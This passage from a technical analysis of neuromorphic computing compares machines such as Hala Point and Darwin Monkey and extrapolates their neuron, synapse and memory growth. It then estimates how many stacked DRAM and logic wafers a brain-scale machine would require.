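| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | 100 million | 98 billion | 768 | 300 W | – | installed |
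| DeepSouth | 2023 | "brain scale" | – | – | – | – | announced |
| Hala Point | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 1,152 | 2,600 W maximum | 20 at full capacity | installed |
| SpiNNaker2 | by 2025 | 5.2 billion | – | – | – | – | announced |
| DarwinWafer | 2025 | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 64 | 100 W | – | installed |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | over 2 billion | about 96 billion | 960 | 2,000 W typical | – | installed |

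The neuron counts for BrainScaleS-1, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker2 come from Kudithipudi and colleagues, whose group includes builders of several of these machines. AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip* gives the totals for Pohoiki Springs, an earlier Intel system, and for SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester. SpiNNaker has a million processor cores, 18 on each chip, which the article lists as a million chips. The synapse totals for Pohoiki Springs and Darwin Monkey, and most of the TrueNorth row, are a single chip's figures multiplied by the number of chips.

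Demonstrated runs are much smaller than the machines' capacity. SpiNNaker has a capacity of a billion neurons, but according to Kudithipudi and colleagues, the most anyone had implemented on it was 235 million. In *Neuromorphic Computing Breaks New Ground in Brain Simulation*, Feldman (2018) reports that a SpiNNaker simulation of a piece of cortex with about 80,000 neurons matched the best supercomputer results.

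Hala Point is a box the size of a microwave oven, filled with Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Intel (2024) states that it can run all 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster, but describes no test of either speed. Intel does describe a test of energy efficiency, which fed random noise to a layered network of about 30 million neurons, less than 3% of capacity. Sandia National Laboratories, which owns the machine, confirms in *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that it arrived in early 2024. Craig Vineyard, who leads the work there, said his team was still developing algorithms that could use a system of that size.

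The boldest claims are about DeepSouth, and they have the least evidence behind them. In December 2023, Western Sydney University's *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built* announced a machine that would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, enough for 100 trillion synapses at about two spikes a second each. Data Center Dynamics reported that the machine was due by April 2024 and that its builders had shared little about the hardware. No results from a brain-scale run seem to have appeared since.

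Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) says Darwin Monkey has run a version of the language model DeepSeek and simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains, but Liu and Lu's Chinese newspaper report, *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世* (2025), describes the brain simulations as preliminary. Neither account gives the simulations' speed. A macaque has roughly 6 billion neurons, almost three times as many as Darwin Monkey, though the university describes the machine's count as approaching a macaque's.

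Two announcements from 2026 concern smaller systems. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a single Peking University chip that models brain structures in real time by storing and processing data in one memory array. The speedup is relative to NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) reports a rack in Singapore with 16 million neurons, but these are living human cells, so the rack is not neuromorphic hardware in the sense used here.

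### DarwinWafer

Most large neuromorphic machines consist of separately packaged chips on circuit boards. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that sending spikes across a board is several orders of magnitude worse in bandwidth, delay and energy than keeping them on a chip. They instead attached 64 Darwin3 chips, the type used in Darwin Monkey, face down to an interposer, a 300-millimetre silicon wafer that carries the wiring between them.

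The team screened each chip before mounting it. This avoids most of the yield problem of making one giant circuit, although the interposer still has to work across its full width. The device has one layer of chips on a layer of wiring, with no stacked transistors.

One of the main difficulties was that the finished wafer warped too much for the team to solder it to a circuit board, because silicon and packaging materials expand by different amounts when heated. Instead, the team bonded small boards to the back of the wafer and clamped it against a bed of spring-loaded pins, which make up for the unevenness. Each chip has its own metal heat sink.

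When the wafer used 99.7 watts, its chips averaged 34 °C and the hottest reached 36 °C. The supply voltage never dropped by more than 10 millivolts. Zhu and colleagues also report 4.9 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation and a peak speed of 64 trillion operations a second. At 4.9 pJ per operation, the peak speed would take 314 watts. The same energy per operation would limit a wafer using 100 watts to about 20 trillion operations a second, so the temperatures were probably not measured at full speed.

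The team then ran two simulations. The first put two copies of a zebrafish brain on one chip, each with 70,000 neurons and 640,000 synapses. The second used 32 chips to simulate a mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses. To check the results, they compared a table of the connections in each simulation with one for the real animal. The Spearman correlation between the tables was 0.896 for the zebrafish and 0.645 for the mouse.

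A Spearman correlation ranks the connections in each table from weakest to strongest and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. The squared scores mean that one ranking accounts for about 80% of the variation in the other for the zebrafish and 42% for the mouse. The scores measure how much of the wiring pattern the chips preserved. They are not evidence that the simulated neurons fired like an animal's or that the model behaved like one. Zhu and colleagues do not report how fast the simulation ran relative to biology.

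They suggest that the mouse scored lower because mammalian brains are more complex. Their model was also much smaller than a real mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons. Thirty-two Darwin3 chips can nominally hold 75 million neurons, enough for the whole brain, but the simulation used only 13% of that capacity, with about 53 synapses per neuron.

### Extrapolating the neuron count

If the number of neurons doubles every T years, growing from N₀ to N takes

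t = T × log₂(N / N₀)

Going from Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons to 86 billion takes 6.2 doublings. If the count doubles every 1.5 years, that will take about 9 years, until 2033. Doubling every 3 years would take about 19 years, until 2043, and doubling every 5 years would take about 31 years, until 2055.

The starting machine affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. Darwin Monkey, with about 2.26 billion neurons in 2025, needs 5.3 doublings to reach human brain scale, which would happen in 2033, 2041 or 2051 if neuron counts double every 1.5, 3 or 5 years. Starting from the 5.2 billion neurons announced for SpiNNaker2 leaves only four doublings, or 6, 12 or 20 years at the same rates, but this counts an announced system as if it were already built.

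Some forecasters, such as the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, have assumed a doubling time. Past machines support doubling times from about 1.1 to 5 years, depending on which machines are compared. Intel went from 100 million neurons in 2020 to 1.15 billion with Hala Point in 2024, and Zhejiang University went from just over 100 million in 2020 to 2.26 billion with Darwin Monkey in 2025. Both doubled about every 1.1 years. The timeline by Kudithipudi and colleagues starts around 1960 with the Mark I Perceptron, which had 520 neurons. Growth from there to Hala Point averages one doubling every 3 years. The record for installed capacity has grown more slowly since 2019, when SpiNNaker reached a billion neurons. It little more than doubled in the six years to Darwin Monkey, a doubling time of about 5 years.

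Intel's and Zhejiang's machines grew quickly partly because they were catching up. In 2020 they had a tenth of SpiNNaker's existing capacity, so their growth is a poor guide to how fast the record will rise. A doubling time of 3 to 5 years fits the records better, but six or seven machines from a handful of laboratories are too few to establish a reliable trend, and one large order could change it. Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, which is only about twice the size of the SpiNNaker2 machine already announced.

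### More chips or better chips

A buyer can double a machine's neuron count by ordering twice as many chips. Seventy-five Hala Points would contain 86 billion neurons and about 86,000 chips, only 50% more chips than SpiNNaker has. They would use at most 195 kilowatts, about twice as much as SpiNNaker. A buyer with enough money has therefore been able to match the human brain's neuron count since about 2021, when Intel introduced Loihi 2.

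Joining that many chips into one working network would still be a serious engineering problem, but it wouldn't require a new kind of chip. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* reports that congested links between chips limited application performance on Pohoiki Springs, which had only 768 chips. Loihi 2 has faster links, and its direct chip-to-chip wiring extends to 16,384 chips, or about 16 billion neurons. A larger machine would need another way to connect groups of chips.

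A machine's total neuron count can be a poor measure of its chip technology. Darwin Monkey overtook Hala Point in neuron count even though its chips pack neurons less densely. It has twice as many neurons but fewer synapses, and it uses almost ten times as much silicon.

Figures for individual chips do not depend on how many chips a buyer ordered. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compiles the chip areas and most of the energy figures used here.

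| Chip | Year | Neurons per chip | Synapses per chip | Neurons per mm² | Synapses per mm² | Synaptic operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 1 million | 256 million | 2,300 | 600,000 | 38 billion |
| Loihi | 2018 | 131,000 | 128 million | 2,200 | 2.1 million | 42 billion |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | 1 million | 120 million | 32,000 | 3.9 million | about 146 billion |
| Darwin3 | 2022 | 2.35 million | 100 million | 6,600 | 280,000 | 183 billion |

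The number of neurons per chip has grown since 2014, while the number of synapses per chip has fallen by more than half. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip* explains that Intel kept the number of transistors about the same between its two chips but used more of them for neurons, which meant slightly fewer synapses. Hala Point, with 1.5 times as many chips as Pohoiki Springs, therefore has 11.5 times as many neurons but only 1.3 times as many synapses.

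Density did improve, because Loihi 2 is about half the size of Loihi. From TrueNorth to Loihi 2, neurons per square millimetre doubled about every 1.8 years and synapses per square millimetre every 2.6 years. Part of this gain came from replacing a 28-nanometre manufacturing process with a much finer one, an advance that conventional chips shared. Darwin3 uses a 22-nanometre process and is well below Loihi 2 on both measures.

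### Energy per operation

Energy use has improved more slowly. DarwinWafer's 4.9 pJ is about a fifth of the 26 pJ that Ma and colleagues list for TrueNorth, so efficiency has doubled about every 4.6 years. The target, based on the brain's energy budget, is 0.02 to 0.2 pJ. At that pace, it would take 21 years to reach 0.2 pJ and 36 years to reach 0.02 pJ.

These figures are uncertain, however. Katti and colleagues report 2.5 pJ for the same TrueNorth chip, a tenth of the figure in Ma's table. The difference is probably due to idle power, which adds less energy to each operation when a chip processes more spikes. If the lower figure is the fair one, DarwinWafer uses no less energy per operation than a chip from 2014. The 23.6 pJ listed for Loihi comes from simulations run before Intel had the finished chip.

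The figure for Loihi 2 needs the largest correction. Katti and colleagues list 0.067 pJ per operation, which would put the chip inside the target range. This matches Intel's result of 15 trillion operations per joule on a conventional deep network. In that test, only a tenth of the possible connections existed and a tenth of the neurons were active, so the chip had to perform only about 1% of the full network's multiplications. Intel's operation count apparently includes the skipped ones too. Intel also reports that Hala Point processes 380 trillion synapses per second. At 2,600 watts, that is 6.8 pJ per synapse processed, about a hundred times the listed figure.

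Some small chips use much less energy per operation. Ma and colleagues list DYNAPs, a mixed-signal chip made with an old 180-nanometre process, at 0.417 pJ per operation, about twice the easier target. But it has 1,024 neurons on 44 square millimetres, or about 23 per square millimetre. Nobody has yet combined energy use that low with the density of Loihi 2.

### Storage is further behind than speed

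Today's neuromorphic machines are fast enough to match the brain but have far too few synapses. Hala Point can perform 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, which is within the brain's likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. But it has only 128 billion synapses, less than 1/700 of even the lower estimate for the brain. Each of its synapses can process about 3,000 spikes a second, while a synapse in the brain receives about one.

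Hala Point's synapses also have little memory each. Each Loihi 2 core has up to 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory, or about 18 gigabytes across the whole machine. Divided among 128 billion synapses, that is just over one bit each. At 30 bits per synapse, a brain-scale machine would need about 20,000 times as much memory as Hala Point.

| Quantity | Hala Point | Brain-scale machine | Doublings | Years at 1.5, 3 or 5 years per doubling |
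|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.15 billion | 86 billion | 6.2 | 9, 19 or 31 |
| Synapses | 128 billion | 100 trillion | 9.6 | 14, 29 or 48 |
| Synaptic memory | 18 gigabytes | 375 terabytes | 14.3 | 21, 43 or 72 |

The last row is the best guide to a brain-scale count, because that milestone requires every synapse to have its own stored strength. Using it more than doubles the forecast wait. A forecaster who uses the first row is predicting a machine with as many neurons as a brain but very few connections.

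Buying more machines could still shorten any of these waits. At Hala Point's capacity, 100 trillion simple synapses would take about 780 machines with 900,000 chips. They would draw about 2 megawatts, which is not much for a large data centre. Storing 30 bits per synapse would take about 20,000 machines and 53 megawatts. Loihi chips have no separate DRAM, so a larger network always needs more chips. Intel therefore treats density as the main economic problem and concludes that the technology's commercial prospects depend on fitting more into each chip.

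### Why neuron counts are hard to compare

On most digital chips, a neuron is an entry in memory. A Darwin3 core has one set of arithmetic circuits that updates up to 4,096 neurons in turn, and its capacity is the number of entries it can hold. SpiNNaker runs its neurons as software on ordinary processor cores, so its capacity depends on the size of its external memory and the complexity of the neuron model. For this reason, Ma and colleagues consider it impossible to compare SpiNNaker directly with other chips.

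The machines and the brain also differ in how many synapses each neuron has. At full capacity, TrueNorth has about 256 synapses per neuron, Hala Point 111 and Darwin3 43, while the brain has at least 1,000. Synapses range from one bit on TrueNorth to 16 bits on Darwin3. Darwin3 can let many synapses share one stored weight, which saves much memory in image-recognition networks because they repeat the same pattern of weights across the picture. Sharing doesn't save memory in a network where each synapse has a different learned weight.

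Repetition can also inflate a neuron count. Before DeepSouth, researchers at the same university built a simulator from standard programmable chips. In *An FPGA-based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator*, Wang, Thakur and van Schaik (2018) explain that they organised their neurons into columns modelled on those of the cortex because storing every connection of a large network separately would take too much memory.

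Builders also have different aims. In an interview in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester distinguishes machines for AI tasks from machines for modelling brains. Intel compares Hala Point's capacity to an owl's brain but states that the machine is not intended for neuroscience modelling. For AI tasks, a builder can use whatever kind of neuron works best, while a brain model needs realistic connections and timing.

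Kudithipudi and colleagues consider neuron counts an intuitive but incomplete measure of progress. They define neuromorphic computing "at scale" as the ability to work at the size, speed and energy that complex real-world tasks require, and include algorithms and software in that definition. The features they consider necessary include sparse activity and connections, hierarchical organisation, communication without a central clock, and connections that can change while the machine runs. They also want systems that can track their own energy and memory use.

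Kudithipudi and colleagues identify software as one of the largest gaps. Programmers often have to work close to the level of individual circuits, and a network written for one machine may not run on another. The field has no agreed benchmarks, so builders report energy, speed and accuracy in whatever combination they choose. It also lacks a mathematical proof that neuromorphic machines are better at an important problem, whereas quantum computing has had one since Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers. Kudithipudi and colleagues believe the lack of such a proof has almost certainly reduced investment.

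They even question whether neurons and synapses are the right units for designing these machines. They hope for a breakthrough like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that ran on two GPUs and set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They think such a breakthrough might come from a small system.

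## Working out how many stacked wafers a human-scale machine would take

Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points at the capacity Intel states, partly because the chips keep every synapse in on-chip memory, which takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. Kumar, Wan and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Human-Scale Brain Computing Using 3D Wafer Scale Integration*, calculated that a human-scale machine built by stacking whole wafers of DRAM and processors would need 144 wafers. Their machine has only a third of the brain's neurons, and with 2026 memory it would need about 45 wafers. A machine with all 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would need about 144 wafers, even with 2026 memory.

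### The 2017 design

The design bonds logic wafers, which carry thousands of simple processors, to DRAM wafers that hold the processors' memory. Each processor and its share of memory form a node that has one gigabyte of DRAM and simulates about 250,000 neurons. The processors run a simplified algorithm modelled on the cortex. The algorithm advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, with about 1% of the neurons active in each step.

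The study also models which neurons connect to which, because this determines how many messages must travel across the machine. It assumes that 90% of connections are local, like those in the brain's grey matter, and 10% are long-range, like the white-matter fibres that join distant regions.

Kumar and colleagues applied the design to three sizes of machine. They concluded that technology nearing readiness could reach the scale of a primate's brain, but that a human-scale machine would need significant further innovation. The human-scale machine would have 29 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. It would use 16 logic wafers holding 110,592 nodes, 128 DRAM wafers and 66 kilowatts of power.

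The wafer count follows from a few divisions:

- 29 billion neurons on 110,592 nodes is about 262,000 neurons per node, or 262 million synapses.
- One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which leaves about 30 bits for each synapse.
- 110,592 nodes with a gigabyte each have 111 terabytes in total.
- Spread over 128 wafers, that is 864 gigabytes, or about 6,900 gigabits, per wafer.
- A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,000 square millimetres, so the memory density is about 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre.

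In general, for S synapses of b bits each, memory density d and wafer area A, the number of DRAM wafers is

W = S × b / (d × A)

At the time, no demonstration had stacked more than four wafers. Kumar and colleagues wanted to stay under 30 layers, and calculated that this would require memory about ten times as dense. Their calculation is consistent with the formula, since ten times the density reduces 128 DRAM wafers to 13, for a total of 29 with the 16 logic wafers.

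### Why the wiring passed and the memory failed

Bandwidth and delay were much less of a problem because the simulated brain is slow. With 1% of neurons active in each tenth of a second, the average neuron fires 0.1 times a second, at the low end of the likely range for a real brain. A node produces about 26,000 spikes a second. Each spike has about 100 long-range targets, so the node sends 2.6 million messages a second to other parts of the machine. At roughly 42 bits per message, that is only 110 megabits a second.

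Nodes also have to forward one another's messages. Each of the 16 logic wafers has 6,912 nodes in a grid about 83 nodes wide, and a message between two random nodes would take about 60 hops. The average node would then forward nearly 7 gigabits a second. Wan and Iyer (2018), in *Fine-Pitch Integration Technology for Cognitive System Scaling*, assume wires 2 micrometres apart that each carry 1 gigabit a second. At that rate seven wires would be enough, and one side of a node has room for about 1,600.

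The margin for delay is even larger. Wan and Iyer allow 20 nanoseconds for a router to handle a message and 1 nanosecond for the wire to the next node, so sixty hops take about 1.3 microseconds. The machine has 100,000 microseconds to finish a step.

One wire can carry millions of messages in turn, but synapses can't share memory this way. Each synapse needs its own bits all the time, even if it receives a spike only once every ten seconds. Running the brain more slowly would therefore relax the requirements for wires and processors but would not reduce the number of DRAM wafers.

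### Simulating the traffic

Wan, who co-wrote the 2017 study, tested communication more thoroughly in *Three-Dimensional Wafer Scale Integration for Ultra-Large-Scale Neuromorphic Systems* (Wan, 2017), which was a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles. The thesis compared a stack of wafers with the usual arrangement of chips on circuit boards. Both simulated machines used chips modelled on IBM's TrueNorth. Wan merged the cores in groups of 16 so that each neuron could have 1,024 synapses instead of 256, which reduced the number of neurons to a quarter.

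The long-range connections came from a published map of a macaque's brain. Wan used 266 of its regions, gave each an equal share of the machine's neurons, and sent spikes between regions with the probabilities in the map. One region received 4.7 times as many spikes as it sent, and the chips in the middle of the machine were the busiest because many routes crossed there. Local connections followed measurements from rat cortex, where the chance of a connection falls steeply with distance. Fewer than 0.1% of them reached four or more cores away, so Wan assumed that local traffic never left a chip.

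The average delay also depended on where Wan placed each region. Random placement in the smallest stack gave an average of about 160 nanoseconds. Wan then used a method from circuit design that repeatedly divides the machine in half and swaps regions between the halves to reduce the traffic between them, which lowered the average to about 115 nanoseconds.

Stacking also helps messages that travel far, because they can take what Wan calls an express lane, a chain of vertical connections (vias) that bypasses the routers on the wafers in between. Vias are so short and narrow that Wan could assume a lane between every pair of wafers. Express lanes across a wafer would take up much more area.

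The later simulation by Wan and Iyer gives these results:

| Neurons | Circuit boards | Stacked wafers | Longest delay, boards | Longest delay, stack | Communication power, boards | Communication power, stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 billion | 27 | 4 | 1.9 µs | 0.42 µs | 170 W | 0.1 W |
| 1.1 billion | 266 | 32 | 3.6 µs | 0.45 µs | 2,210 W | 1.7 W |
| 8.7 billion | 2,128 | 266 | 6.7 µs | 0.69 µs | 18,400 W | 73 W |

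The stack's delays were 4 to 10 times shorter, and it used hundreds of times less power for communication. Most of the power saving comes from the links. A high-speed connection between boards uses at least 20 picojoules (pJ) per bit because it has to send many signals through few pins. The stack has so many wires that each can run slowly, using about 0.2 pJ per bit.

By the usual counts, the largest machine is about a tenth of a human brain. Wan and Iyer call it 90% because they assume a brain of 10 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The stack's advantage in power shrank from about 1,700-fold in the smallest machine to 250-fold in the largest. Between the last two rows, the number of neurons rose 8-fold and the stack's communication power rose 44-fold, probably because messages had to cross many more wafers. If power kept growing that steeply, a stack with 86 billion neurons would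 need nearly 5 kilowatts for communication alone. Wan also left out the routers' power and warned that it could become a significant part of the total in a large system.

Bandwidth was again well below the limit. The busiest chip in the largest stack handled 14.8 gigabits a second. For a machine running 100 times faster, a table in Wan's thesis gives 1.48 terabits a second for the busiest chip, while the text gives 33.4 terabits. Wan estimates that even the higher figure is about a hundredth of the limit.

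The wafer counts can't be compared directly with those in the 2017 study, because Wan's machine keeps its synapses in on-chip memory beside the logic and has no DRAM wafers. Its 266 wafers store about 2.4 terabytes in total, slightly less than the capacity of three of Kumar's DRAM wafers. This is workable only because the TrueNorth-style grid, like a crossbar, needs no addresses and so uses about 2 bits per synapse instead of 30. Even so, a machine of this kind with 86 billion neurons would take more than 2,500 wafers.

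### Redoing the sum with 2026 memory

DRAM has become much denser than the 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre implied by the 2017 study. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, lists 0.431 to 0.447 for chips that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were producing, and 0.239 for China's CXMT. Micron reports that its newest generation fits over 30% more bits on a wafer than the previous one, which suggests about 0.57. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, estimate 0.59 for SK hynix's latest low-power memory, although a Samsung chip of the same type has only 0.36.

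These are all flat chips, and a chip made for stacking loses some of its area to vertical connections. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SK hynix's stacked HBM3 memory has 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory. The same loss would reduce 0.45 to about 0.24. That is probably too low, because the vias in HBM are spaced much further apart than the 2 micrometres Wan assumed.

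The next table gives the number of DRAM wafers at each density. The first two rows are calculated at one gigabyte per 262,000 neurons, and the others at 30 bits per synapse. The number of logic wafers grows with the number of neurons, at the study's 6,912 nodes per wafer.

| Machine | Memory | Logic wafers | DRAM at 0.1 Gb/mm² (2017 study) | At 0.24 (room for vias) | At 0.45 (2025 production) | At 0.59 (newest, estimated) |
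|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each | 111 TB | 16 | 128 | 53 | 29 | 22 |
| 86 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each | 328 TB | 48 | 380 | 157 | 84 | 64 |
| 86 billion neurons, 10¹⁴ synapses | 375 TB | 48 | 435 | 179 | 96 | 73 |
| 86 billion neurons, 10¹⁵ synapses | 3,750 TB | 48 | 4,341 | 1,786 | 953 | 727 |

The study's own machine is now close to its target. At 0.45 gigabits per square millimetre, it takes 29 DRAM wafers and 16 logic wafers, or 45 in total, and the newest memory reduces the total to 38. Getting under 30 still requires about 1 gigabit per square millimetre. Memory density is now four to six times the study's figure, or less than three times if 2025 memory loses as much area to vias as HBM3 does.

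A full-brain machine with 10¹⁴ synapses takes 96 DRAM wafers and 48 logic wafers at production density. Better memory alone could not bring the stack under 30 layers, because the logic wafers already exceed that limit. If newer transistors cut each processor to a quarter of its area, the 48 logic wafers would become 12 and the total would be 108.

The wafer count depends most on the number of synapses. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses raises the DRAM wafer count from 96 to 953, and nobody knows where in that range the brain lies. Storing 128 bits per synapse, as Fiala proposed, would raise it from 96 to 407. Across the whole range of densities, from 0.24 to 0.59, the count falls only from 179 to 73. A more accurate synapse count would therefore improve the wafer estimate more than data from the next generation of DRAM would.

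Changing the type of memory could matter even more. Ahmad and colleagues report a density of 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre for flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. At that density, two wafers could hold 375 terabytes. But flash takes tens of microseconds to read, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM, and its cells wear out after a limited number of rewrites. It might suit a machine whose synapses seldom change but would be a poor choice for one that learns constantly.

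### What the processors would have to do

The rate of activity and the length of the time step affect whether 48 wafers of simple processors could keep up, but not the number of DRAM wafers.

An activity level of 1% is low but defensible. Even at 1 spike a second instead of 0.1, the average node would forward about 70 gigabits a second, a small fraction of what its wires can carry.

The 100-millisecond step is harder to defend. The common learning rule for spiking networks depends on which of two neurons fired first within a few tens of milliseconds. Both spikes would usually fall in the same step, so the machine would lose their order even if it ran in real time.

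With 1-millisecond steps, a processor that updates all its neurons at every step would make 262 million updates a second instead of 2.6 million. For integrate-and-fire neurons, this comes to 1 to 3 billion arithmetic operations a second, which a simple processor might manage. Traffic would stay the same if the neurons fired no more often. But if 1% of them fired in each millisecond, the average neuron would fire 10 times a second and traffic would rise a hundredfold. The average node could still handle this, but the busiest ones might not.

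The design would not work with more detailed neurons. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a compact model of a pyramidal cell, needs about 10 million operations a second, so a node with 262,000 of them would need 2.6 trillion a second. The study's 66 kilowatts come to 0.6 watts per node, so the processor would have to be nearly as efficient as an H100 on low-precision arithmetic.

The choice of algorithm is probably the weakest part of the study. Kumar and colleagues sized the processors for one simplified account of what the cortex does. Nobody has shown that this account is enough for human-level cognition, and a different one could need more arithmetic, more bits per synapse or both. Their result is therefore evidence about a brain-scale count and, with coarse time steps, about real-time operation at brain scale. It is only weak evidence about when a human-level neuromorphic system might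 arrive.

The power figure is also surprisingly high for so little activity. The human case processes about 2.9 trillion synaptic events a second, so 66 kilowatts comes to 23,000 pJ per event, compared with 4.9 pJ per synaptic operation on DarwinWafer. Most of the power presumably goes to processors and memory that run whether or not any neurons spike. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons, the machine would use nearly 200 kilowatts. Kumar and colleagues considered the heat from their own version manageable.

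### One tall stack or many short ones

At a DRAM density of 0.45 gigabits per square millimetre, the machine's 144 wafers could form 48 separate stacks of three, each with one wafer of logic and two of DRAM. Each stack would hold 1.8 billion neurons and 7.9 terabytes, just enough memory for its share of 10¹⁴ synapses. Three layers is one fewer than the four already demonstrated in 2017. If vias took as much space as they do in HBM3, each stack would need five layers.

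The stacks would then have to exchange spikes through cables, which Wan regards as the main drawback of using separate wafers. Connectors at the edge of a wafer are at least about a millimetre apart, while vias can be 2 micrometres apart over its whole surface. The 20 wafers of BrainScaleS-1, for example, fill five equipment racks and use between 10 and 100 kilowatts, by Wan's account.

For a machine that runs at the brain's speed, though, cables look fast enough. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second, the long-range connections carry 10¹² messages a second. If each message has 50 bits and all of them leave their stack, the total is 50 terabits a second, or about 1 terabit a second per stack. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 940 contacts around its edge at 1-millimetre spacing. At the 28 gigabits a second that Wan assumes for a fast link, half of those contacts could carry 13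 terabits a second, which would be enough even if the neurons fired once a second.

At 20 pJ per bit, the cables would use about 1 kilowatt at the lower firing rate and 10 kilowatts at the higher one. Both are large compared with a brain's power use, but they are at most about 5% of the 200 kilowatts the rest of the machine would use. Optical links might use less.

Sending fewer messages would save more. A neuron with 1,160 synapses has about 116 long-range ones. If these all lie in five other stacks, the neuron can send one message to each stack, where it is copied to the individual synapses. This would reduce the traffic by a factor of 23.

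Splitting up a machine need not take as much power as Wan and Iyer's 18.4 kilowatts for circuit boards. Each of their boards has about 4 million neurons, so almost every long-range message must leave its board and pass through several others. By the figures in Wan's thesis, more than half of the 18.4 kilowatts is a fixed 4.7 watts per board. A three-wafer stack would have over 400 times as many neurons as one of these boards.

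A tall stack is therefore unnecessary for a brain-scale count or for real-time brain scale. Its advantage is that it is more compact. Wan's process thins each wafer to about 10 micrometres, so the silicon in 144 layers would be about 1.4 millimetres thick and take up a tenth of a litre, less than a brain. Forty-eight short stacks, each with its own connectors and cooling, would not fit in the 15 litres suggested for compact brain scale. The tall stack might fit, depending on how much space its cooling needs, but it would draw nearly 200 kilowatts, about a thousand times the 200-watt limit.

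## Judging how far chips can be stacked

A machine with 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses would need 144 wafers if built with 2026 memory, while recent demonstrations have stacked about nine. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes a nine-layer stack by the Japanese memory company SAIMEMORY, Intel and two partners, with one layer of logic and eight of DRAM. The team thinned the silicon in each DRAM layer to about 3 micrometres. The record was four wafers in 2017, when Kumar and colleagues published their design.

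Stacks grew from four layers to nine in nine years, doubling about every eight years. At that pace they would reach 144 layers in the late 2050s. This forecast is weak because it is based on only two stacks, and no product has needed a hundred layers. Checking each fabrication limit separately is more informative, since some of them barely matter for a brain-scale machine.

### Links between layers

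Two chips bonded face to face can have about 14,000 signal connections per square millimetre, while a chip attached to the back of another through TSVs can have about 1,500, according to TSMC figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). The lower figure applies to any stack of more than two wafers, because it has to use backs as well as faces.

Even 1,500 wires per square millimetre is more than enough at the brain's speed. Each node in the 2017 design, a processor with its own gigabyte of DRAM, takes up about 10 square millimetres of a logic wafer. If neurons fire once a second, the processor reads about 8 gigabits a second from memory and forwards about 70 gigabits a second of messages. A stack with 48 logic wafers has 48 nodes above one another, which together handle about 3.7 terabits a second. Sending all of that through a single layer would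 take 3,700 wires at 1 gigabit a second each, and the area of one node has room for 15,000.

SAIMEMORY's stack has about 13,700 vias for 1.125 gigabytes of memory, roughly the amount in one node. The node would need eight vias to read its synapses.

Finer vias would still be useful because they leave more room for memory cells. Kurshan, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *A Case for 3D Integrated System Design for Neuromorphic Computing* that Kumar and colleagues considered vias 1 micrometre wide and 2 to 2.5 micrometres apart. That spacing gives about 200,000 vias per square millimetre, over a hundred times the density of TSMC's face-to-back stacks.

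Hybrid bonding leaves little room for error. The polished surfaces can vary in height by only about 0.2 nanometres, and a particle smaller than a micrometre can hold them apart across many pads. A factory building a 144-layer stack would have to make 143 of these bonds without a failure.

Alignment is a smaller problem. In May 2026, imec and the equipment maker EV Group bonded two wafers with copper pads 200 nanometres apart, and the pads were less than 40 nanometres out of line on every chip of a 300-millimetre wafer (imec, 2026). Van Gerven (2026) notes in *Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers* that imec's best spacing a year earlier was 300 nanometres. If each wafer in a 144-layer stack were aligned to the one below, random errors of 40 nanometres would add up to about half a micrometre, which vias 2 micrometres apart could probably tolerate. Errors of that size in the same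 direction would add up to nearly 6 micrometres, so the factory would need to align every wafer to a common mark.

Products are well behind the laboratory. TSMC offers a spacing of 6 micrometres for logic, and Intel ships a server processor at 9.

TSMC's targets have also slipped. In 2024, it planned to reach a 4.5-micrometre pitch in 2026 and a 3-micrometre pitch in 2027, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress*. By 2026, it had delayed the 4.5-micrometre target by three years, to 2029. Adoption is slow partly because the lower chip in a stack needs vias, which become available later than the transistors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6 micron pitches today* quotes a TSMC executive who expects vias for the 3-nanometre process only around 2027, although chips made with that process have been on sale since 2023.

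### Transistors on top of transistors

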